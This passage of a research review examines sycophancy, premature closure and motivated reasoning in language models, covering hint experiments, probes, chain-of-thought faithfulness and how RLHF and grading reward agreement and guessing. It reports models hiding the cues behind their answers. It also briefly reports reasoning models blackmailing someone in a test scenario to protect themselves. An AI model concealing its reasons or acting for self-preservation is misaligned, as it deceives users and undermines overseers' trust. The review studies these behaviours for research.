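Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic if we measure only its response to users. But it also ignored most suggestions from credible sources, so its independence looks partly like a refusal to reconsider. Differences in confidence could explain this, because a model that is surer of its answers will move less no matter who disagrees. To hold confidence constant, the researchers compared each model with and without instructions to resist sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made models less responsive to other sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the four models above).

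They also looked for shared mechanisms inside smaller open models. They found a tiny group of parameters that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on standard tests, but they were less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The researchers had not used those corrections to choose the parameters, so the result suggests that sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections partly depend on the same parts of the network.

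These findings suggest that giving way and holding on to an answer are partly opposite ends of one scale of how readily a model revises what it has said. Making a model less sycophantic could then make it more prone to what Kruglanski calls freezing. But one scale can't explain everything, because in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment a model's resistance depended on whether the visible answer was its own. GPT-5.6 and Claude may have the same bias.

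The four-case test could be used to check this account by varying who expresses the doubt. "Nobody can really say" should have more effect coming from a film encyclopedia than from the user if models are mainly updating on new information, and more effect coming from the user if they are mainly trying to please them.

### Separating agreement from praise inside a model

Researchers use "sycophancy" for both false agreement and flattery. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether these have the same cause. They studied three behaviours, using questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view:

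- Sycophantic agreement is repeating a false claim, such as that 18 − 12 = 5.
- Genuine agreement is repeating a true claim, such as that 18 − 12 = 6.
- Sycophantic praise is flattering the user, for example by calling them brilliant, whether or not the claim is true.

For each behaviour, researchers averaged the model's activations over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't. The result is a direction, a list of numbers they can add to the activations to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it. This is called steering. If two behaviours have the same cause, steering one should also change the other.

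In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise was largely unrelated to both throughout. Steering one behaviour left the other two nearly unchanged, and results were similar in two smaller models.

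There is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement. Strengthening either false agreement or praise did little to increase the other.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, the model agreed with almost every true claim and almost no false ones. Strengthening a single, general tendency to agree would have increased false agreement but left genuine agreement unchanged, because it was already as high as it could go. Weakening the same tendency would have reduced genuine agreement but left false agreement near zero. The steering experiment produced these results, so it can't rule out a single tendency. The different directions in the middle layers are better evidence, although they may partly reflect whether the user's claim is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues also report that the behaviours remain separable on a harder benchmark, where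 they did not require the model to know the answer. These limits should matter less there.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in several parts of a model, but that the direction they found worked poorly for steering.

None of this tests closure. A researcher could look for a direction that makes a model answer unanswerable questions when the user expresses no view. If steering along it also made the model more likely to accept a user's false claims, closure and agreement would share at least one cause. The model should sometimes make each mistake before steering, so that both rates can rise or fall.

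### Disputes over what counts as sycophancy

Whether closure and sycophancy overlap also depends on the definition of sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly, as in stating agreement, or indirectly, as in leaving out an objection. Of these papers, 44 studied open agreement with a checkable false claim, but only one studied indirect deference to the user's abilities.

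A model's sycophancy ranking can depend on how sycophancy is defined. *SycEval*, which tests whether models abandon facts, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while *ELEPHANT*, which tests responses to personal problems, ranks it as the least. Both rankings can be right because the tests measure different behaviors.

Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they often disagreed about what it includes. The reliability of a single researcher's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average ratings were much more reliable (0.960), so they give a usable ranking despite the disagreement between individuals. Changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objects had the highest average rating, 2.13.

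One behaviour on the list is a model's confidence following the user's, regardless of the evidence. This closely matches what the four-case test would detect, because such a model would settle an open question for a confident user and reopen a settled one for a doubtful user. The researchers rated it 1.40 on average, so they generally saw it as sycophantic, but it did not fit clearly into either the group about positions or the group about persons.

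Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) classifies replies by what the model aligns with (a fact, a judgement or a feeling), how it shifts toward the user and how much harm results. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and object that researchers don't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a rating scale for checking this, but a user who welcomes a confident answer may not notice that the evidence doesn't support it.

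The most useful definition of sycophancy for comparing closure with agreement is one that Ye and colleagues attribute to Atwell and colleagues. A model is sycophantic under this definition if it moves further toward the user's position than a rational agent would after seeing the same evidence. The definition works when no answer is known to be correct, and it treats pushes toward doubt and certainty the same way. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what a rational agent would do. That was easy in the latitude task because the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, but it would be much harder with a user whose expertise is unknown.

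## Whether models reason toward a conclusion already chosen

A model that gives way to a user often writes an argument for its new answer that makes no mention of the user's suggestion. Researchers call this motivated reasoning, Kunda's term for people who reason toward a conclusion they want. The case for applying the term to models has three premises:

1. A cue that is not evidence changes the model's answer.
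2. The reasoning the model writes defends the new answer.
3. That reasoning conceals the cue.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion that the model chose its answer first and that the answer then directed the reasoning. A cue might instead shift the reasoning a little at each step, so that the model reaches the new answer only at the end.

### The same question with and without a hint

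Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested three small open models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, school science, common sense and algebra. Each model answered every question without a hint. It then answered the question again once for each option, with a hint that this option was correct. There were three kinds of hint:

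- A sentence said that an expert had indicated the answer.
- The conversation already contained a reply with the answer, as if the model had written it, and the user asked the model to explain its reasoning.
- A tag in the prompt labelled one option as the correct choice.

Mirtaheri and Belkin sorted the replies by comparing the answers with and without the hint. Suppose the question is who played Annie in the 1982 film, and the hint favours Alicia Morton.

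| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivated | Quinn | Morton |
| Resistant | Quinn | Quinn |
| Aligned | Morton | Morton |

The models rarely switched to an option the hint had not named. If the extra text had only made them change answers they were unsure of, they would have switched to those other options more often, so the hints did make the models more likely to choose the named option.

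By this definition, a model is "motivated" if it would have answered differently without the hint. This doesn't imply that the model wants any particular answer, and it doesn't depend on whether the new answer is right. The hints named every option, including the correct one, so a model that switched from the wrong answer, Morton, to the right one, Quinn, on an expert's word would also count as motivated.

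The planted earlier reply changed the most answers, and the tag changed the fewest. Gemma, the smallest model, switched more often than the other two. Hints also worked much better on common-sense questions, where several options can seem reasonable, than on algebra, where the models often kept their original answer.

### Whether the hint is evidence

An expert's opinion is normally evidence. How far it should move a model depends on the expert's accuracy and the model's confidence, as with the adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a question has four options and the expert is right 80% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other three. If the expert says "Morton", the model should multiply the odds of Morton against Quinn by 12 (0.8 divided by 0.2/3). It should then switch to Morton if it had given Quinn a probability of 0.5 and Morton 0.2, but not if it had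 given Quinn 0.9 and Morton 0.05.

A model that reasoned perfectly would switch answers more often on loosely constrained questions, because it would be less sure of them. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, reports a related pattern in its experiments, where unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model's initial belief was weak. Salience and a habit of agreement would also have more effect on a weak belief, so we can't tell from this pattern which of them is at work.

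The hints in these experiments were worthless, but the models could not detect this. The expert in Mirtaheri and Belkin's test backed every option equally often. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a similar test, the hint cites a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject but is always wrong. A model that sees one question at a time can only judge the hint by how reliable such sources usually are.

A better test would make an answer attractive without suggesting that it is true. One hint in *Lie to Me* comes closer by stating that an automated grader expects a particular letter. That offers a reward, but graders usually have the right answers, so the hint is also evidence. The earlier example of two sisters betting on different actresses avoids this problem.

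### Defending an answer and hiding a cue

When the conversation contained a planted earlier reply, the user asked the model to explain its reasoning, so a model that argued for the planted answer was partly doing as asked. Because the planted reply changed more answers than any other hint, some of the strongest evidence of rationalization comes from prompts that encouraged it.

The evidence of concealment is weaker still. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded reasoning that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". A check with GPT-5 nano suggested that this filter caught nearly every mention. They did not filter replies to the planted answer, so those replies may mention it openly.

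Leaving out a cue is also different from hiding it. The prompts told the model to think step by step, which asks for a solution, not a list of influences. A student who shows her working seldom adds that a friend told her the answer, but her working still misleads a teacher who wants to know whether she could have solved the problem alone. A model's reasoning can mislead a user in the same way. A more direct test would be to ask the model afterwards whether the hint had affected its answer, because a false denial would be much closer to concealment than silence is.

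### Predicting a switch before the model writes

Mirtaheri and Belkin recorded a model's activations after it had read a question, the answer options and a hint, but before it had written anything. They trained probes on these activations to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted answer, then tested the probes on new questions. Given one random case where the model switched and one where it didn't, a probe scored the first higher 65–82% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of question or hint. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

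They also compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the full reasoning and judged whether the model would have chosen the same answer without the hint. Probes that used only activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and probes at the end of the reasoning did better. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on many labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano had only a description of the hint. A stronger model might also have judged the reasoning better.

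Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to the hinted answer early and then generate a justification. But the probes could succeed without any early commitment, by detecting that the model is unsure or that the hint conflicts with the answer it leans toward. Similarly, a teacher who knows which pupils are unsure can predict who will change their answers after hearing from an expert, before any of them has decided. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they don't know which features their probes use or whether those features affect the answer.

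They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. When Qwen answered academic questions with an expert hint, a probe in one of the middle layers was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to close to 25% midway through, which is chance with four options, and rose to 95% at the end.

A likely reason is that each probe uses the activations at only one token. At the start, the model has just read the hint. Midway through, the activations may mostly concern the fact or calculation that the model is writing about. At the end, the model is about to pick an option, so the hinted one becomes relevant again. The hint stays in the conversation and the model can draw on it at any point, so a probe's failure in the middle doesn't mean the information is gone.

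Mirtaheri and Belkin show this rise and fall for only that one combination of model, questions and hint. For Qwen and Gemma, probes at the end of the reasoning identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in every setting, and the probes did well even when the model had not followed the hint. Information about the hint can therefore be present at the end of the reasoning even when the hint did not decide the answer.

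### How a hint influences the reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the written reasoning itself carries a hint's influence. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", always in favour of a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the share of replies giving that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and did the following:

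1. Cut the reasoning off after a given sentence.
2. Put the part that remained under the same question, with no hint.
3. Had the model continue from there 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer.

As Macar and colleagues kept more of the reasoning, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint slightly biases many decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often comes before such a check, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

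Reasoning written with a hint in the prompt can lead a model that never saw the hint to the hinted answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. This doesn't show that the original model reached its own answer gradually, because a model that had already chosen an answer could still write reasoning that leads to it step by step. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could keep the hint in the prompt but replace the reasoning with reasoning the model wrote without one. If the model still gave the hinted answer, the hint would be affecting the answer directly.

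The drop in checking resembles the one-sided search that Kunda describes in people. But a model that treats the professor as a good source should be more confident in the hinted answer, and might check less for that reason.

Other evidence suggests that single sentences can matter a great deal. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026), users talked about their personal circumstances for several messages before suggesting a wrong answer to a science question. One user, whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami, asked what happens at tectonic plate boundaries and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but then mentioned the village and switched to the user's suggestion.

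Duszenko looked for such turning points in one 8-billion-parameter model by having it complete its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after. He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. At least one strong anchor appeared in 87% of the reasoning traces that ended in the user's answer. These sentences were most common 5–15% of the way through a trace.

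However, the 509 conversations contained 1,462 of these anchors, an average of nearly three each. A model can't lose 50 points three times without regaining some in between, so the sentences don't commit it as firmly as the word "anchor" implies. Duszenko also kept questions that the model had answered correctly in as few as six of ten attempts without pressure. Some of the wrong answers may therefore be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the user's suggestion.

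Duszenko concludes that agreement develops during the reasoning and that the prompt does not fix it in advance. This is compatible with Mirtaheri and Belkin's results, because their probes, which are right 65–82% of the time, leave much of the outcome unexplained. The prompt may make a switch more likely, and the reasoning may then determine whether it happens.

Models can also justify inconsistent answers when there is no hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) compares models' answers to logically opposite questions, such as whether film A is longer than film B and whether B is longer than A. A model may answer yes to both and give reasoning that looks sound each time. The paper argues that models often favour an answer from the start and then rationalize it. It concedes that recalling different facts on different occasions could produce a similar pattern,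 but argues that other evidence favours rationalization.

### What a motive would add

The hint experiments show that a cue can change an answer and the reasoning that leads to it. To call this a motive is to claim, in addition, that the system is disposed to reach a particular conclusion because of some value that the conclusion has for it. This need not involve feelings, and it makes predictions that a simple response to a cue does not:

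- If the valued conclusion changes while the evidence and the prominence of each option stay the same, the answer should change with it.
- If one argument for the conclusion fails, the model should look for another.
- The model should examine evidence against the conclusion more critically than evidence for it.

Macar and colleagues observed a drop in checking that is relevant to the last of these, but they did not separate it from the effect of greater confidence. A fair test would be to give the model two equally strong arguments, one for the valued conclusion and one against it, and see whether it looks for flaws mainly in the one against.

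What a model writes about its own motives is poor evidence of what drives its choices. Macar and colleagues also studied four reasoning models in a scenario where they blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences, and any similar ones that appeared later, had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) report consistent patterns in how much motivation models say they have, but these self-reports would need a similar test before they could count as evidence of a motive.

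### Giving models something to want

Studies of motivated reasoning in people vary what the participants want. Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) did the same with models in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* to test for wishful thinking, or judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. They told four models the probability of an event, such as drawing a blue ball from an urn or a team winning a match, then asked how likely it was. In some prompts the model answered as itself. In others it imagined being in the situation or played a named character, and the outcome ranged from highly undesirable to highly desirable.

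Across four kinds of event, only two cases showed clear wishful thinking, both when a model played a character who cared about a sport. Yongsatianchot and Marsella then tested six more models in a second experiment that used only the urn. Some prompts now told the model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it, and some added that the character felt really hopeful. Three models showed wishful thinking. In every case below, the prompt gave the probability as 50%.

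| Model and event | Estimate for a highly desirable outcome | Estimate for a highly undesirable outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, football | 66.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 62.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, urn | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, urn | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, urn | 52.5% | 45.0% |

Three models gave estimates above 50% when the character was hopeful, even though the character had no stake in the outcome. Wishful thinking can't explain this, so the models seem to have been acting out the word "hopeful".

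The experiments left little room for wishful thinking, because the prompt stated the answer. Kunda found that people reach a desired conclusion more easily when the question is vague.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models about 60 situations with no stated probabilities. They asked separately for the chance of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and the chance of the corresponding bad one. They report that 14 models were optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic.

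But their measure can't show optimism. It is defined as

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

which is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100. If a model puts the chance of passing at 60% and the chance of failing at 50%, its skew is +10, which they count as optimistic. If it swaps the two figures, its skew is still +10. A model that always says 80% for success and 20% for failure has a skew of 0, however unrealistic its hopes. A positive skew means that the model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions, which is closer to salience than to wishful thinking.

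When a prompt stated the probability, all the models repeated it. This supports the suspicion that Yongsatianchot and Marsella's prompts made wishful thinking unlikely.

### Political loyalty and role-play

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models that had no assigned identity. The original studies had 8,558 participants in total. In one, people read about an energy law. Some learned they would have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree with their party more. Others learned they would have to justify their opinion, which encouraged accuracy. The other studies varied whether science had been politicized, how polarized the parties were, or how much an issue affected the participant.

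For each study, Pate and colleagues ranked the experimental conditions by people's responses and by each model's, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means opposite rankings. The highest score was 0.53, and only three of the 22 scores were positive and statistically significant. They could not make another 18 comparisons because the models had declined to answer too often.

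Pate and colleagues conclude that models do not reproduce human motivated reasoning. The resemblance was weak, but 17 of the 22 scores were positive. The scores also don't isolate the effect of motivation, because the conditions differed in their arguments and topics as well. A model could respond to motivation just as people do and still score badly because it judged the arguments differently.

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result by giving eight models personas. They used eight personas, based on political and demographic attributes, and tested the models on tasks from two human studies. Models with a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than models without one. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence on gun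 control correctly when the correct conclusion agreed with their assigned politics.

Both figures are the largest effects found, not averages. The 90% is a relative increase, which could mean a rise from 50% to 95% or from 10% to 19%. The gun-control result is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the headline result, because that effect depends on which side the evidence supports. A persona could make a model worse at judging headlines without making it favour any conclusion.

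Role-play could reconcile these findings. Telling a model with no party to justify its affiliation gives it little to defend. A persona gives it an affiliation, and the model has learned from a great deal of text how people with that affiliation argue. It may then make a partisan's mistakes because they fit the character, just as Claude gave a football fan's estimate when it played one. Prompts intended to reduce bias had little effect in Dash and colleagues' study, perhaps because they conflicted with the instruction to play a partisan.

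One of Pate and colleagues' results complicates this explanation. In their study of politicized science, they gave some of the models demographic personas, and those models still did not reproduce the human results. But the study concerned fracking and carbon nanotubes and did not ask anyone to justify a party affiliation, so the personas may have had little to do with what the models had to judge.

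A direct test would have the model drop the persona after misreading the gun-control figures, then ask it what the figures show. To keep the earlier answer from influencing the new one, the researchers could delete the persona's conclusion but keep its written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues also hid the earlier answer in their experiment on first answers. If the model now read the figures correctly, the mistake would have been part of playing the persona. If it repeated the mistake, the researchers would compare it with a model that had seen the same figures but never had a persona. A higher error rate after the persona would show that the one-sided reasoning could still mislead the model after it dropped the persona.

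## How training may reward settled answers, and what changes this

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested finished models, so they don't show how the models came to behave as they do. Researchers have proposed two causes in training. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" would teach a model to guess, and human raters who prefer agreeable replies would teach it to give in to users. These can conflict when, for example, a user wrongly insists that Alicia Morton played Annie in 1982, because a rater may like a reply that agrees, but it would earn no marks against an answer key.

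### Why guessing pays

Some guessing starts before anyone grades the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one at a time. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues argue that after this stage, the model's error rate on facts like birthdays should be at least the share of those facts that appeared only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no errors.

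Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading discourages this. A right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. The same is true of a guess with a 1% chance.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain. By the scoring rule introduced earlier, a penalty of *c* makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 75% here. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is why ordinary grading favours any guess at all. An examiner can also start from the threshold. To make answering pay only above a confidence of *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*),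 which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

The grading rule can reverse how two models rank. Suppose each model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that always guesses gets about 72 right, so ordinary grading ranks it above one that abstains on the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser scores about −12 and the other model still scores 60.

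Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. They recommend stating a confidence threshold in the instructions of established benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence alongside all the others.

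Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives; they did not compare two copies of a model trained under different grading. Benchmarks also test models that are already trained, so they can cause guessing only if developers use similar rewards in training or choose between versions of a model by their scores. The poor abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models fits the argument, because developers often train such models by checking their answers against a key. GPT-6 Astra often abstained on the Arctic questions, so guessing is not inevitable, but this result doesn't show which part of its training prevented it.

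Kalai and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their definition of an error, but the incentive applies to those too. Suppose the answer key for "Who played Annie?" accepts Quinn, Morton or Wallis. Naming any one of them earns full marks, while asking which film the user means earns nothing. This rewards a model for naming one actress and stopping there, even if it could list all three. Penalising errors wouldn't change this, because none of the three names counts as an error. The grader would have to give credit for a useful question, or more credit for a complete list than for one name.

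### When training amplifies agreement

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people comparing replies were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Such a preference could affect a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described earlier in which a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict raters' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes an assistant more agreeable. (They are a different group from the Shapira, Cheng and Orgad who compared users with other sources.)

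They consider a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's reward and β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Let *A* be 1 if a reply agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(*A*, *e*^(β*r*)) / *Z*,

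where *Z* is the average of *e*^(β*r*), which is always positive. The covariance, Cov, measures whether two quantities tend to be high together, and both it and *Z* refer to the replies that the model would give before this training. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the average of *e*^(β*r*) is higher for replies that agree with the user than for replies that don't. If training pushes only lightly, it is enough to compare the average rewards themselves.

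Suppose a model agrees with the claim about Morton in 20% of its replies and corrects the user in the rest. If agreeing replies get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0, agreement rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2.

Harder training can also reverse the direction of the change, which a developer who checked only the average rewards would miss. Suppose corrections always have a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and one in ten, perhaps because it is especially charming, has a reward of 5. Corrections have the higher average (1 against 0.5), and light training (β = 0.1) lowers agreement from 20% to 19%. Harder training (β = 1) favors the few high-reward replies so strongly that agreement rises to 59%.

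The effect also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the first example with β at 1 would raise agreement to less than 3%. Models should therefore end up less sycophantic about facts they are sure of than about things they are unsure of. Yang and colleagues found such a difference between known facts and deep puzzles, though the effort of checking the user's answer explains it equally well.

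### Raters who prefer agreement

Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and larger differences bring the probability closer to certainty. Under this assumption, Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections when raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are positive. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing the agreeing reply to the probability of choosing the correction.

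The reward can favour correction on average even when raters usually choose agreement, because strong dislike of a few agreeing replies can outweigh a mild preference for the rest. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten different agreeing replies. They choose each of nine replies over the correction 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which is absurdly servile, only 1% of the time. Overall they choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds of choosing agreement are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction on average.

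Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge. For each question, they told a model to write 64 replies endorsing the user's mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Training could make a model worse on that large share, though corrections scored higher on most prompts. The model was also told which position to take, so the scores may differ from those of replies it would have given without that instruction.

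Next they had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction, but it is unsurprising that choosing replies by a reward that favours agreement produces more sycophancy. Their comparison of a model before and after RLHF is more informative. The model was more sycophantic overall after RLHF. If rewards mostly favour correction, that increase may come from large changes on a minority of prompts or from rare, very high rewards, but the comparison doesn't show which.

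The best-known case in a deployed product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew because it had made ChatGPT too agreeable. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI's explanation was that later stages of training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what people preferred. The theorem predicts this result if those signals favoured agreement. But this is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own release, and Shapira and colleagues point out that this kind of evidence doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the method used to optimise it.

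Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as users do when they rate a chat. They did not test this. A simple test would be to have the prompt's author and a stranger rate the same replies.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a false belief. In the first example, a penalty of 1 would bring agreement back to 20%, but no lower, because the penalty only stops training from making the model more sycophantic. They have not trained a model with it, but cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Penalizing justified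 agreement too could teach a model to reject good corrections.

The theorem applies to any behaviour that a reward might favour, including closure. Let *A* be 1 when a reply gives a single answer to an open question. Training makes such replies more common if they tend to earn higher rewards than replies that ask a question, list possible answers or abstain. This explanation doesn't assume a motive, and researchers could measure the difference in reward with the same reward models. Shapira and colleagues measured it only for agreement with false beliefs, so their results are evidence about sycophancy, not closure in general.

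### Rewarding resistance to pressure

If rewards cause sycophancy, changing the reward should reduce it. To test this, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built 800 groups of training examples. Each group has a question, such as whether governments should introduce a universal basic income, and two passages that support opposite answers. The user always pushes for the same answer, whether as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate. When the passage supports the other answer, the model has to disagree with the user to follow the evidence.

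Mohsin and colleagues first trained each model on replies written without any pressure. They then had it write four replies to each prompt and trained it to favor those that scored above the average of the four. The score combines five terms, most of which compare the reply with a "baseline", a reply to the same question and passage without the pressure.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
| --- | --- |
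| Pressure resistance | Rewards a reply that doesn't contradict the baseline |
| Context fidelity | Rewards a reply that follows from the baseline |
| Position consistency | When the passage opposes the user, rewards taking the passage's side |
| Agreement suppression | Penalises hedging and endorsing the user's opinion |
| Factual correctness | In mathematics and physics, rewards a reply that follows from the baseline |

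The last term has the same formula as context fidelity, so in practice it gives that term extra weight on factual questions.

The clearest gains came on SycophancyEval, a benchmark with forms of pressure that were absent from the training. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models tested were sycophantic 69–80% of the time before training and 53–64% after, a drop of 16 or 17 percentage points for each model. This is good evidence that training can make models less likely to follow a user's suggestions, though they still followed wrong ones more than half the time. Sycophancy after "Are you sure?" fell by at most 4 points, but it had started at 6% or less.

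It is less clear that splitting the reward into five terms produced the gain, because Mohsin and colleagues did not train a model on the same examples with a conventional single reward. They did remove one term at a time from Llama 3.1's training, and each removal mostly worsened the behaviour that the term targets. For example, the measure of how far replies drift under pressure was 0.031 with all five terms and 0.155 without the pressure term. But on factual questions, drift was only 0.030 before any training, and the first round of training raised it to 0.143. For this model, the pressure term seems mainly to have reversed an increase caused by the first round. Drift on opinion questions did fall, from 0.068 to 0.031, but the paper prints identical final results for Llama 3.1 on both kinds of question, so one set may be a mistake.

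The opposing passages guard against stubbornness, because a model that always gave the same answer would contradict one of them. When the passage opposed the user's opinion, Llama 3.1 kept to the passage's position in 95.8% of replies on opinion questions, up from 89.7% before training. The paper's dedicated measure of faithfulness to the passage is harder to interpret. The main text treats a high score as good, but under the different definition in an appendix, a high score means the model ignores the passage. The evidence also always arrived with the question, so the results don't show whether the trained models would accept a good correction after they had answered. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that this is harder for models.

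Mohsin and colleagues did not test whether their models asked needless questions or could still abstain. Abstention is a concern because the agreement term penalises phrases such as "the evidence is mixed". When the evidence really is mixed, this reward would push the model toward premature closure. The instructions for writing baselines also told the model to state its position in the first sentence. In discussing users who are emotionally invested in an opinion, Mohsin and colleagues concede that directness can sometimes override appropriate humility.

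An early version of the training failed in the opposite way. The model drifted toward short, hedged replies that all scored about the same, so it had nothing to learn from. Mohsin and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward to very short replies and limiting how far the model could move from its starting point. Small changes to a reward can evidently produce either evasiveness or overcommitment, so a fall in sycophancy alone doesn't show that a model has learned to follow the evidence.

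### Teaching a model to ask

In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) directly changed how a model handles ambiguity. In their test, a conversation mentions several things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, but "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. The model can ask which one the user means, give a hedged answer or explain both. Explaining only one counts as a mistake.

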